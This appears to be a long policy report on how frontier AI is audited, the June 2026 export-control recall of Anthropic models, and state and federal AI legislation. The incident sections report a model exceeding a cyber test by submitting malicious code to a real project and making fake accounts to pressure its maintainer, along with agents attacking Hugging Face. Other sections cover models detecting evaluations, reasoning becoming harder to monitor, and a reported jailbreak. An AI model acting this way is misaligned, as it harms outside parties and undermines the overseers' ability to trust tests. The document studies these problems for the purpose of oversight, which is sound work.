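|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Whether an ordinary user can get dangerous help | Nothing before June 1, then how well the safeguards work |
| Model without safeguards | What the model can do if its protections fail | How well it hacks, and perhaps a tendency to leave its test environment |
| Internal records | Whether the company ran its tests as described, and how it uses the model | The 92 days spent writing its successor's code, and the April break-in if the company logged it |
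| Staff interviews | Who knew about a problem and who made the decisions | Whether anyone noticed the break-in and let the test continue |

Each kind of access in the table supports different claims, and more of one does not make up for a lack of another. A year of testing through the public interface would not reveal the April break-in, and staff interviews would not show whether the model could help someone make a pathogen.

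*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses such differences to define four *AI Assurance Levels*. Each level describes how much confidence an audit justifies, so an audit could in principle find with high assurance that a company's safeguards are poor.

At level 1, auditors spend a few weeks to a few months on one system. They can query several versions of the model, switch some safeguards off and read a limited set of internal documents. Level 2 takes months at least. Auditors also get records of how the company allocates computing power, information about past incidents and full safety documentation. They interview staff in several departments, rerun a sample of the company's own tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers use.

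At level 3, auditors work with the company for several years and can inspect the model's inner workings and pursue any concern. At level 4, they could rule out deliberate deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues consider level 1 the best of current practice and recommend that the leading developers reach level 2 soon. When they wrote in January, neither level 3 nor level 4 was technically or organisationally feasible.

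METR's weeks at Anthropic reached level 2 in length and range of material, though only for one question, which suggests that the near-term goal is realistic. The gap between level 2 and the higher levels matters more for the proposals, because two rivals trying to verify each other's slowdown would need something like level 4. Each would worry about being cheated, and lower levels can catch honest mistakes but are less likely to catch fraud.

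Brundage and colleagues also warn that an audit can be correct about what it examined but still give a misleading picture of the company. Auditors may study the flagship product while the company uses a riskier model internally. The company may also give a model a new tool after the audit, which changes its abilities considerably without changing its weights. The researchers want findings to come with stated assumptions and to expire when those assumptions stop being true, which could happen within a month.

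### Models that suspect a test

Even with good access, outside experts can see only how a model behaves during a test. One of UK AISI's evaluations went wrong in a way that illustrates this problem, and both the institute and Anthropic have written about it at length.

In July 2026, UK AISI identified an incident in an evaluation that required Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, and it ran without the cyber safeguards of Anthropic's general-release models. In nine of 43 runs, it went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI (2026) reports that in the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure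 the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt caused no real-world harm.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in simulation for UK AISI. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the exercise. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. A model's claim that "this is only a test" may therefore be an excuse. The researchers recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model seems to think the situation is simulated.

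Good behaviour in tests is hard to interpret. UK AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, and newer models did better. But they disagree about whether the newer models were better trained or more aware of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

By December there was more reason to suspect that models could tell when they were being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Such awareness makes a clean result weaker evidence of safety. Suppose a model would break into outside systems in 5% of real tasks but always behaves when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test 96% of the time, testers can expect break-ins in only 0.2% of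 runs (5% of the remaining 4%). In a batch of 43 runs, they would have about a 92% chance of seeing none. They would then probably report that the model behaves well, even though its break-in rate in real tasks is 25 times the rate expected in testing.

Small samples would be a problem even if the model did not suspect it was being tested. Forty-three clean runs would show, with 95% confidence, only that it misbehaves less than about 7% of the time. To rule out a rate of one in a million with the same confidence, testers would need around three million clean runs.

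My invented model is a worst case. A model can consider that a situation might be a test without concluding that it is, and a model that notices a test may still behave as it would otherwise, as Anthropic asks Claude to do. A model that was just as suspicious during ordinary work would also be less of a problem, because its behaviour in tests would carry over. In the summer's incidents, models behaved worse because they believed a target was simulated, so suspicion can make test results too alarming as well as too reassuring.

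Evaluators need to estimate how much a model's suspicion that it is being tested changes its behaviour, and in which direction. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 offers little or no such estimate. The company did examine the model's internal activity during automated audits, and judged that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the transcripts, up from 32% for Claude Opus 5. That figure is more worrying than the 96% because it concerns choices rather than passing thoughts, but it doesn't show whether the choices became better or worse. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* had already listed among its limitations that such awareness might be more common than the company believed.

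Examiners have also relied on reading a model's written reasoning, which is how they learned about many of these suspicions, and other methods cannot yet fully replace reading it. UK AISI says frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without writing their reasoning down, and are better at controlling what that reasoning shows when asked to. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) say in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind that finding, that some of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening faster than they expected. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which drew on 25 expert interviews, had warned in May that this could affect audits before release, monitoring in use and investigations after an incident.

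### Staff, money and qualifications

METR's assessment took about 27 person-weeks to answer one question about one company. At that rate, the ten four-risk reviews a year that Anthropic's framework could require would take about 1,100 person-weeks, or two dozen people working full time. The $84 million a year that IFP wants for CAISI would pay for such a team several times over. (Tests of biological risk may need laboratories, which would cost more.)

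Finding those two dozen people is therefore a bigger obstacle than money. They would need to understand how frontier models work, and many would also need expertise in hacking or virology. CAISI is not currently well placed to recruit them. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) calls it "tiny" and reports that it has stopped publishing its research and has no permanent leader.

An AI company has too many records for people to read them all. When Anthropic widened its search for break-ins, the first scan alone flagged 9.2 million transcripts for closer review. One person spending a minute on each would need about 77 years of full-time work, and the team that METR has placed at Anthropic has six members. Anthropic used Claude for the review. An outside examiner who did the same would be relying on the company's own model to check its models. Using a rival's model would avoid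 that conflict, but few companies would give a competitor their internal records.

The government's tests of hacking ability are classified, so a private evaluator without security clearance cannot see the questions or judge the results. The officials who run those tests might not see the company's internal records, because no publicly known rule or agreement requires the company to share them. Quite possibly, nobody outside a company sees both the tests and the records. Clearing more private evaluators would help, but the process can take months and excludes many foreign researchers, who make up a large part of the field.

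There is also no agreed definition of an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the Accord does not define auditors' qualifications, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could both keep their promise with audits of very different quality. A firm might help design a company's safeguards and then be paid to assess them. Desai's firm sells AI audits and would benefit from formal qualifications, but she is right that the Accord leaves these terms undefined.

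Some states have started to write rules for auditors. Brundage and colleagues want a national non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that inspects American accounting firms. The government would approve its standards, and it could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI, so they too have a stake in the market such rules would create, though they also have most of the relevant experience.

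Even METR, which is unpaid, might fail a strict test of independence. It has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those companies' employees. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has.

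The point about authority is correct, and goodwill doesn't fix it. The charge of dependence is harder to reconcile with METR's published criticism of Anthropic's risk reports. Examiners can criticize a company where they have friends, but the public has to take redacted evidence on trust, so it has good reason to want an examiner with fewer friends there.

### What outsiders have caught

Outside examination still has some value. Its defenders can reply that an examiner who can't prove a model safe is still useful if they find some of what the company missed, and several cases from this year support that argument.

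Anthropic's fourth break-in is the clearest example of a company finding a problem because it had to prepare its records for outsiders. When Anthropic searched its test records in July, it used AI agents to choose which transcripts to examine, and they overlooked a set from tests with internet access. Staff noticed the missing set in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). That set contained a January incident involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Accountants know this effect of outside review well, and it would disappear if examiners accepted whatever summary the company chose to send.

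UK AISI's test of Mythos 5 also showed that the model would deceive and pressure a real person to finish a task. The examiners found this out by letting it happen, after Anthropic had already launched the model. UK AISI then paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and reconsidered how it designs evaluations, as its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains. It resumed most of its testing around the start of October. Outside examiners run dangerous models too, so each new examiner adds another place where something can go wrong, as had already happened with the outside firm that built Anthropic's faulty tests.

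OpenAI's case is the hardest for defenders of outside evaluation. METR published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on June 26, the day before OpenAI's staff let the agents attacking Hugging Face continue despite an alarm. But an unreleased research model carried out most of that attack, and an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol would not have covered that model, however well METR did it.

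An evaluator based at OpenAI with access to its internal records might have seen the alarm or the agents' message board. That is the best argument for the embedded access that Anthropic now gives METR and that Altman has promised. But the evaluator would still have had to persuade someone at OpenAI to stop the test.

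## Whether governments would use power over releases fairly

The main argument for letting a government order a company to stop is that an evaluator who finds a danger can only ask it to. That argument depends on officials acting on evidence and holding every company to the same standard. In June 2026 the US government twice restricted who could use a new model, once by order and once by request, without a law written for the purpose.

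### The recall of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9. It had the same underlying abilities as Mythos 5, which only approved organisations could use, but more safeguards. On June 12, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick forbidding it to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

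The order applied to foreigners living in the United States, including those who worked at Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it shut off both models for everyone.

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor at the University of Minnesota, sets out both sides' accounts. David Sacks gave the government's account. He said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a *jailbreak*, a way of getting past a model's safeguards, that made a cyber weapon operable. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Sacks said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw Fable, and Anthropic refused.

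Anthropic responded the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially involved asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, already known flaws. Anthropic said other public models could find them without a jailbreak, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the same level of ability. Before the launch, testers from the US government, UK AISI and private organisations had helped attack Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours. None had found a *universal* jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic argued that applying the government's standard to everyone would halt essentially all new releases.

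Outsiders cannot tell who was right, because the government has not published its evidence. Anthropic's description doesn't prove that the jailbreak was harmless, because a request to fix code can produce a list of flaws that an attacker could use. The comparison with GPT-5.5 is more troubling for the government, which left that model on sale. Anthropic made the comparison itself, but CAISI could have checked it.

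### What customers lost and how they got it back

Security teams were using Mythos to find flaws in their own software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic had opened it to more than 150 organisations that month, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Two days after the order, more than a hundred executives, including some from Google, Adobe and Zoom, asked the administration to lift it. They wrote that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders".

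Allied governments lost access too. A week before the recall, the White House had issued a memorandum saying that no company should be able to disable an AI system that American national security staff depend on. Just Security points out that the government then made Anthropic disable such a system for American allies.

On June 26 Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and to its own foreign staff. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Fable stayed off the market until the department lifted all the controls on June 30. Anthropic began restoring Fable the next day, 19 days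 after the recall.

Fable came back with restrictions. Some routine tasks, including coding and debugging, would go to an older model, Opus 4.8, according to RANE's *Anthropic to restore access to Fable 5 AI model* (2026). Anthropic also promised to let federal testers examine future frontier models before release. It would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, Bove adds. Such a scale might have helped in June, when the two sides disagreed about how serious one jailbreak was. But Amazon would be helping to write a standard for a company it invests in and had reportedly complained about.

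### The law behind the letter

Lutnick used export-control law, which had never before restricted access to an AI model. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security can send a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public comment. The bureau had earlier used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

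Under a related rule, giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country, so an export order could apply to an engineer in San Francisco.

The letter probably went further than the law allows. Lutnick relied partly on a regulation about military intelligence services in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the order covered every foreign national, including citizens of allied countries. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also questions whether using a model through the internet is an export at all. The user sends a prompt and gets an answer, while the model's weights stay on Anthropic's servers. The bureau has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and has said that potential access alone does not count as releasing a technology.

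The government could reply that a foreign company can copy much of a model's ability by asking it a huge number of questions and training its own model on the answers, a process called *distillation*. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing this. But the same rules exempt compiled software from the provision on foreigners in the United States, even though a determined engineer can often reconstruct something like the original code from it. Rozenshtein considers the legal basis at least plausible, because a model's answers might be controlled technology if they help someone build hacking tools. He also notes that in January the House had passed a bill to cover remote access, which presumably would have been unnecessary if existing law already covered it.

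A customer sued on June 23. The government lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may never settle the question.

### Who made the decision

On June 18, four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions. In their *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026), they asked what evidence he had, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem, and whether officials had tested other models against the same standard.

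Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export bureau, answered a few such questions at a House hearing in July, according to S&P Global (2026). He said that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He would neither confirm nor deny a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. When a member asked who had done the evaluation, Kessler pointed to CAISI. He also confirmed that the departments of State, Defense and Energy had not formally reviewed the decision, although they would review an ordinary licence application.

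Anthropic already had a bad relationship with the administration. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and the two were still in court. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out. A company in Anthropic's position would reasonably suspect that Lutnick acted out of spite, though Hegseth's remark does not prove it.

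### The staged release of GPT-5.6

The next case involved OpenAI, and it weakens the theory that the government was targeting only Anthropic. The White House's cyber and science offices asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the government's first request to an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

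OpenAI agreed, and on June 26 it gave about 20 companies access. Altman told his staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026). In public he called the limited launch "bad news". Engadget's *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6* reports that OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary but said such a process should not "become the long-term default". On July 8 the administration approved a broad launch.

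OpenAI waited 12 days for a full release, while Anthropic's customers lost Fable for 19 days after they had started using it. OpenAI also faced no threat of prosecution. The difference might reflect hostility to Anthropic, or it might reflect that OpenAI agreed to the government's request while Anthropic, by the government's account, refused to withdraw Fable. The public record is not enough to tell these explanations apart, but both cast doubt on whether cooperation was voluntary. Kessler told the House that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the path set out in the June order.

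The review of GPT-5.6 also suggests that a government can miss warning signs when it examines a release. By the time officials approved the release, OpenAI's staff had missed warnings about the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach, in which GPT-5.6 Sol played a part. Nobody has said that officials knew about those warnings.

### The condition of the testing body

CAISI could make decisions like these fairer by giving officials an independent assessment of each model, but in 2026 it lacked the stable leadership and funding to do so. In April the administration hired a director and removed him within days because of his past work at Anthropic. A former employee can have a real conflict of interest, but an agency can keep that person out of decisions about their old employer and still use their expertise on other work. His successor, Chris Fall, left after about three months, and the head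 of CAISI's parent institute has been acting director since. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News.

Gizmodo's *White House defangs AI testing unit at the worst possible time* reported in June that CAISI's ability to share its findings was also in doubt, and by August Congress was asking why it had stopped publishing them. Kessler's statement that the government makes "its own independent assessments" is therefore hard to check.

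In October the administration was planning to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). They would report to Michael Kratsios, who heads the science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. In November the Associated Press reported, citing two former officials, that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some people think closer ties could bring the centre more money and influence. Critics fear that the White House could soften the centre's findings to please the industry.

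A tougher finding could be political too. Kratsios and Cairncross run the two offices that asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. If the centre's senior testers report to them, the same people will control both the evidence about a model and the decision to restrict it. In June, Nextgov/FCW (2026) reported departures and a significant fall in morale at Cairncross's office, partly because people in government and industry had misgivings about its handling of AI and cybersecurity.

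### A better law, or no such power

Most commentators agree that the government improvised. They disagree about whether a law would make it behave better.

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, wants Congress to act. He argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that the recall, the request to OpenAI and the unpublished review framework together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one. He accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. But he worries about what a president could do with the power in secret. Officials could name the Republican National Committee a "trusted partner" with early access to a model before an election and leave out the Democrats. They could also hold back one company's model while approving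 one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested.

Conner presents these only as possibilities. But by October, companies still had no public rules to hold officials to. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions*, published by Lawfare, that it was unclear which models the framework covered, who could see it, and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments. Such a restriction could shut out UK AISI. Stan (2026) wrote in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that large developers had seen the framework, while the administration had largely left out open-source developers.

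Just Security's essay also treats the sudden swings in policy as evidence that companies and allies need a more stable system. Anthropic expressed a similar view even in its statement on the recall, saying the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

Others think June showed what happens whenever officials can keep a company from serving its customers. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that an administration with this power can extract concessions from developers. The first might concern safety, and later ones what a model is allowed to say. Neil Chilson, a former technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, told Bloomberg Government that companies would spend their time competing for political favours. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's head of AI research, blamed Amodei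 for frightening Washington into acting.

The sceptics have some good evidence. Export law already contained a slower procedure for controlling emerging technologies, with consultation between agencies and public notice, and the House members asked whether Lutnick had followed it. Kessler answered that "is informed" letters do not necessarily go through the usual interagency process. Officials chose the faster route, and they might do the same under a new AI law.

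But refusing to create a licensing power would not have prevented the recall, because no such power existed in June. The order Trump had signed ten days earlier even disclaimed one. The government used an old law that was meant for other purposes and that Congress has largely exempted from the usual rules on public comment and judicial review. Ending officials' control over releases would also require legislation, to take away the powers they already have. On this evidence, the case for a statute is stronger, provided it limits the old powers as well as creating a new one.

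### Which safeguards would have mattered in June

Anthropic's framework includes a rule that officials must treat equally capable models alike. Such a rule would have addressed the most obvious complaint about the recall, because Lutnick would have had to explain why Fable was too dangerous to sell and GPT-5.5 was not. He might have had a good answer, since Fable was built on a stronger model and a better jailbreak might have unlocked more of its capabilities. The rule would also have needed a credible tester to compare the two models, so whether it worked would have depended partly on CAISI's condition.

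Anthropic would also make the government go to court. Under its draft bill, the Commerce Department would have had to prove an imminent risk of mass casualties or enormous losses. The department would have lost if Anthropic described the jailbreak accurately, but might have won if Sacks's description was the accurate one. In either case a judge would have seen the evidence, which Anthropic says it never fully received. Going to court would delay action when the danger is real, though the provisional orders in Anthropic's earlier framework could cover the first few days.

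OpenAI's compulsory test would have helped Fable less, because government testers had already worked on its safeguards before the launch and the jailbreak came to light afterwards. But published results would have helped outsiders judge the dispute, and OpenAI would have known from the deadline in its plan how long GPT-5.6 might have to wait. Amazon could have reported a flaw to Hassabis's standards body instead of the White House, but his plan has no appeals process for a company that disagrees with the result.

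None of this helps much if officials can still use export controls. Anthropic's framework and OpenAI's blueprint would create new procedures but wouldn't clearly prevent that. Anthropic's draft bill would stop other federal agencies from suspending a model, but the government could argue that requiring an export licence is not a suspension. Conner's proposal would cover export controls because it would apply disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override to any restriction on a model, "regardless of the authority used". Under that rule, Lutnick could still have sent his letter, but he would have had to disclose it and defend it before a judge.

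A request like the one OpenAI received is harder to control than an order, because a company that agrees to it has nothing to appeal. OpenAI had good reason to agree, since it had just watched the government shut down its rival's best models. Judicial review might even encourage officials to rely on requests instead of orders. Disclosure would be the most useful protection. If officials had to publish each request, with their reasons and an end date, other companies could at least see whether they were getting the same treatment.

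Export controls are poorly suited to the danger that most worries the companies. If the Commerce Department sent the example model's maker a similar letter on June 4, three days after release, sales would stop and the company's foreign engineers would lose access to the model, but its American engineers could keep using it to write code for its successor. Export controls do not depend on a public release, so the department could have sent the letter in March, but the order would still have restricted only who could work with the model, not what the model did.

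## Whether the companies' proposals changed the law

Since 2023, AI companies have asked for many kinds of legislation, and legislators in the United States and Europe have written much of it, but this does not show that the requests caused the laws. A company can fairly claim to have influenced a law if it made a specific request on record, the text later changed to match, and nothing else explains the change better. Endorsing a bill after it has passed does not count, nor does asking for a clause that an earlier bill contained.

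This test relies on the public record, so it probably understates the companies' influence, particularly where they wanted less regulation. Lobbyists do much of their work in private, and a legislator who expects opposition may drop a clause before anyone asks for its removal.

On that record, an AI company clearly changed one bill that never became law, and industry pressure probably helped weaken another bill that was enacted. Legislators had already drafted most of the new duties that companies called for in 2026.

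### California's SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. By that summer it covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers of these models would have had to write safety plans, be able to shut a model down and hire outside auditors. The state's attorney general could have sued over poor precautions before anyone was hurt.

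In July, Anthropic wrote that it would support the bill if legislators amended it. The company wanted California to penalise developers mainly for causing catastrophes, not for failing to follow precautions that the state had prescribed. It also objected to a state agency that the bill would have created. In August, legislators removed the agency and largely limited penalties to cases where harm had happened or was imminent. Wiener said that the amendments included several, but not all, of Anthropic's proposals. Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

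This is the clearest case of influence, because the bill's author confirmed it. The veto that September is harder to attribute to the companies. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the bill, and OpenAI argued mainly that the federal government should regulate frontier models. But Newsom objected for a different reason, that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Nancy Pelosi and other California Democrats in Congress had also opposed the bill.

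Newsom's stated reason may not have been the decisive one, since a year later he signed a law with the same computing threshold.

### SB 53 and the expert panel

After SB 1047, legislators in several states wrote bills that relied more on transparency and less on liability (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). One of them, California's SB 53, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law also protects whistleblowers and lets the attorney general seek civil penalties (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025).

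SB 53's close resemblance to what Anthropic wanted is better explained by the work of an academic panel than by the company's influence. Newsom appointed the panel when he vetoed SB 1047, to suggest another approach. Its June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 only in September 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it.

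OpenAI has a stronger claim to have influenced one clause. In August 2025, it asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with California's rules if they had signed the European code of practice or a testing agreement with a federal agency. The final law includes a narrower version, under which the Office of Emergency Services may accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of the state's if the federal rule is at least roughly as strict. OpenAI welcomed this as a path toward harmonising with the federal government. Others wanted harmonisation too, but the timing and content of OpenAI's request fit the clause reasonably well.

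Legislators also deleted a requirement for annual outside audits starting in 2030. Technology trade groups were fighting the bill at the time, and The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* describes its signing as the end of a years-long lobbying battle. The lobbying probably influenced the deletion, but legislators seldom publish their reasons for removing a clause.

Companies also influenced SB 53 through their own practice. At the 2024 Seoul summit, sixteen of them promised to publish safety frameworks, and several had already done so. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus on regulating frontier AI, built around implementing and publishing these frameworks. Legislators will meet less resistance when they turn an existing practice into a legal duty, and the public benefits because companies can no longer quietly stop. But this also means that the industry chooses the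 starting point for the law. If the leading companies had routinely let inspectors approve each model, SB 53 might have looked quite different.

### New York's late amendments

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The bill was tougher than SB 53 in several respects and would have banned a company from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, complained that the bill was too broad and could endanger smaller companies.

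The trade association CCIA, whose members include Google, Amazon and Meta, noted that New York's bill would have required incident reports within 72 hours, while California's law allowed 15 days. CCIA also called the bill's threshold for serious harm "more stringent", although the bill would have covered fewer accidents than California's law. It applied to harm to at least 100 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, while California's law applies to harm to more than 50 people.

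Governor Kathy Hochul first proposed replacing almost all of the bill's text with California's. After negotiating with the legislature, she signed the bill in December on the understanding that legislators would amend it. The amendments adopted most of California's definitions and thresholds, cut the maximum fines by 90% and removed the ban on unreasonably risky releases, but kept the 72-hour deadline.

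| Rule | Applies to | Incident reports | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | Developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Within 72 hours | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations |
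| New York, RAISE Act after amendment | Large frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU, AI Act and code of practice | General-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Industry pressure probably contributed to New York's changes. The objections were on record, and most of the text moved in the direction the industry wanted. But Hochul also had her own reasons to copy California. Eight days before she signed, Trump had issued an order attacking state AI laws, and a law that matched California's was easier to defend than one that added to a patchwork of state laws. The pressure also had limits, since the deadline survived even though it was one of the differences CCIA had singled out.

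Six months after New York agreed to drop its ban on risky releases, Anthropic asked Congress to create a power to block such releases. The company may simply have changed its mind after Mythos, but by then the strongest state provision of this kind was already gone.

### Audits in Illinois and California

Illinois based its law, SB 315, on the California and New York laws, and was the first state to require third-party audits, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026). The governor signed the law in July 2026. It takes effect at the start of 2027, and large developers must have annual audits from 2028.

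Lehane lists SB 315 among the state laws that OpenAI has supported, and annual audits are one of the main requests in the company's June blueprint. But Illinois's regular session normally ends on May 31, so legislators had probably voted before OpenAI published the blueprint on June 2. In 2024, OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, which included annual outside audits, so the company seems to have moved toward the legislators on this issue.

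The same is true of two California bills. SB 813 creates a process for approving independent organisations to assess the risks of AI systems. AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence and transparency. The legislature passed SB 813 on August 30, according to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*. CIO Dive reports that OpenAI endorsed both bills on September 9, the same day Newsom signed them. The endorsement therefore came too late to change the text of either bill.

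Lehane wrote that OpenAI had earlier declined to endorse some of the bills but had reconsidered because of the recent jump in what models could do. He still preferred Congress to handle technical assessments.

SB 813's supporters were mostly outside the industry. A California State Assembly analysis lists Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification of AI, as the bill's sponsor, AI safety groups as supporters, and technology trade associations as opponents. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, credited Newsom's expert panel with the idea in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The framework is voluntary, so developers don't have to use the approved assessors.

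### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a code of practice published in July 2025 describes how they can meet them. Thirteen independent experts, among them Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting. Nearly a thousand people and organisations took part, including companies, academics, civil society groups and national governments. The developers also had their own workshops with the experts, which some campaign groups called privileged access.

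OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act.

The code had so many participants and went through several drafts, so tracing a sentence to one company is practically impossible. Meta's refusal to sign does show that the industry didn't get everything it wanted. Europe's influence on the companies is easier to see. A month after the code was published, OpenAI used it to lobby Newsom, proposing that compliance with Europe's rules substitute for compliance with California's. Anthropic's 2026 framework starts at 10^25 training operations, the threshold Europe had already chosen, rather than the 10^26 that American states use.

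Anthropic also borrowed from California's SB 53. It recommends the law's definition of catastrophic risk, and three of the four items in its definition of a critical safety incident come almost word for word from the law. If Congress adopted Anthropic's framework, those passages would seem to show the company's influence, although California's legislators wrote them.

### The first federal draft

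In June 2026, U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. Its main duties would apply to developers with more than $500 million in revenue that train models using more than 10^26 operations. These developers would have to publish safety frameworks covering internal use as well as release, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Fines could reach $1 million per day of violation.

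The draft overlaps considerably with OpenAI's blueprint. Both would give CAISI a basis in law, provide for outside audits, protect whistleblowers and displace state laws. But the dates make it unlikely that either company's published proposal shaped the draft, which is time-stamped 9:26 a.m. on June 2. OpenAI published its blueprint that day, and Anthropic released its framework eight days later. OpenAI's staff could, however, have talked to Obernolte and Trahan before then.

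Much of the section on CAISI also comes from an older bill. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) traces that language to the U.S. Senate's bipartisan *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, introduced in February. The Senate bill would make it the centre's mission to help develop voluntary practices. Senators introduced an earlier version in April 2024, and OpenAI endorsed it that July.

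Parts of the House draft go well beyond what OpenAI asked for. The blueprint's annual audit would check whether a company follows its own safety framework. The draft would require licensed auditors to do this at least twice a year and also judge whether the framework is good enough. They would have to assess whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. They could demand unredacted records, and they would have seven days to tell CAISI if new information overturned an earlier finding. State attorneys general could choose to receive the reports and could sue.

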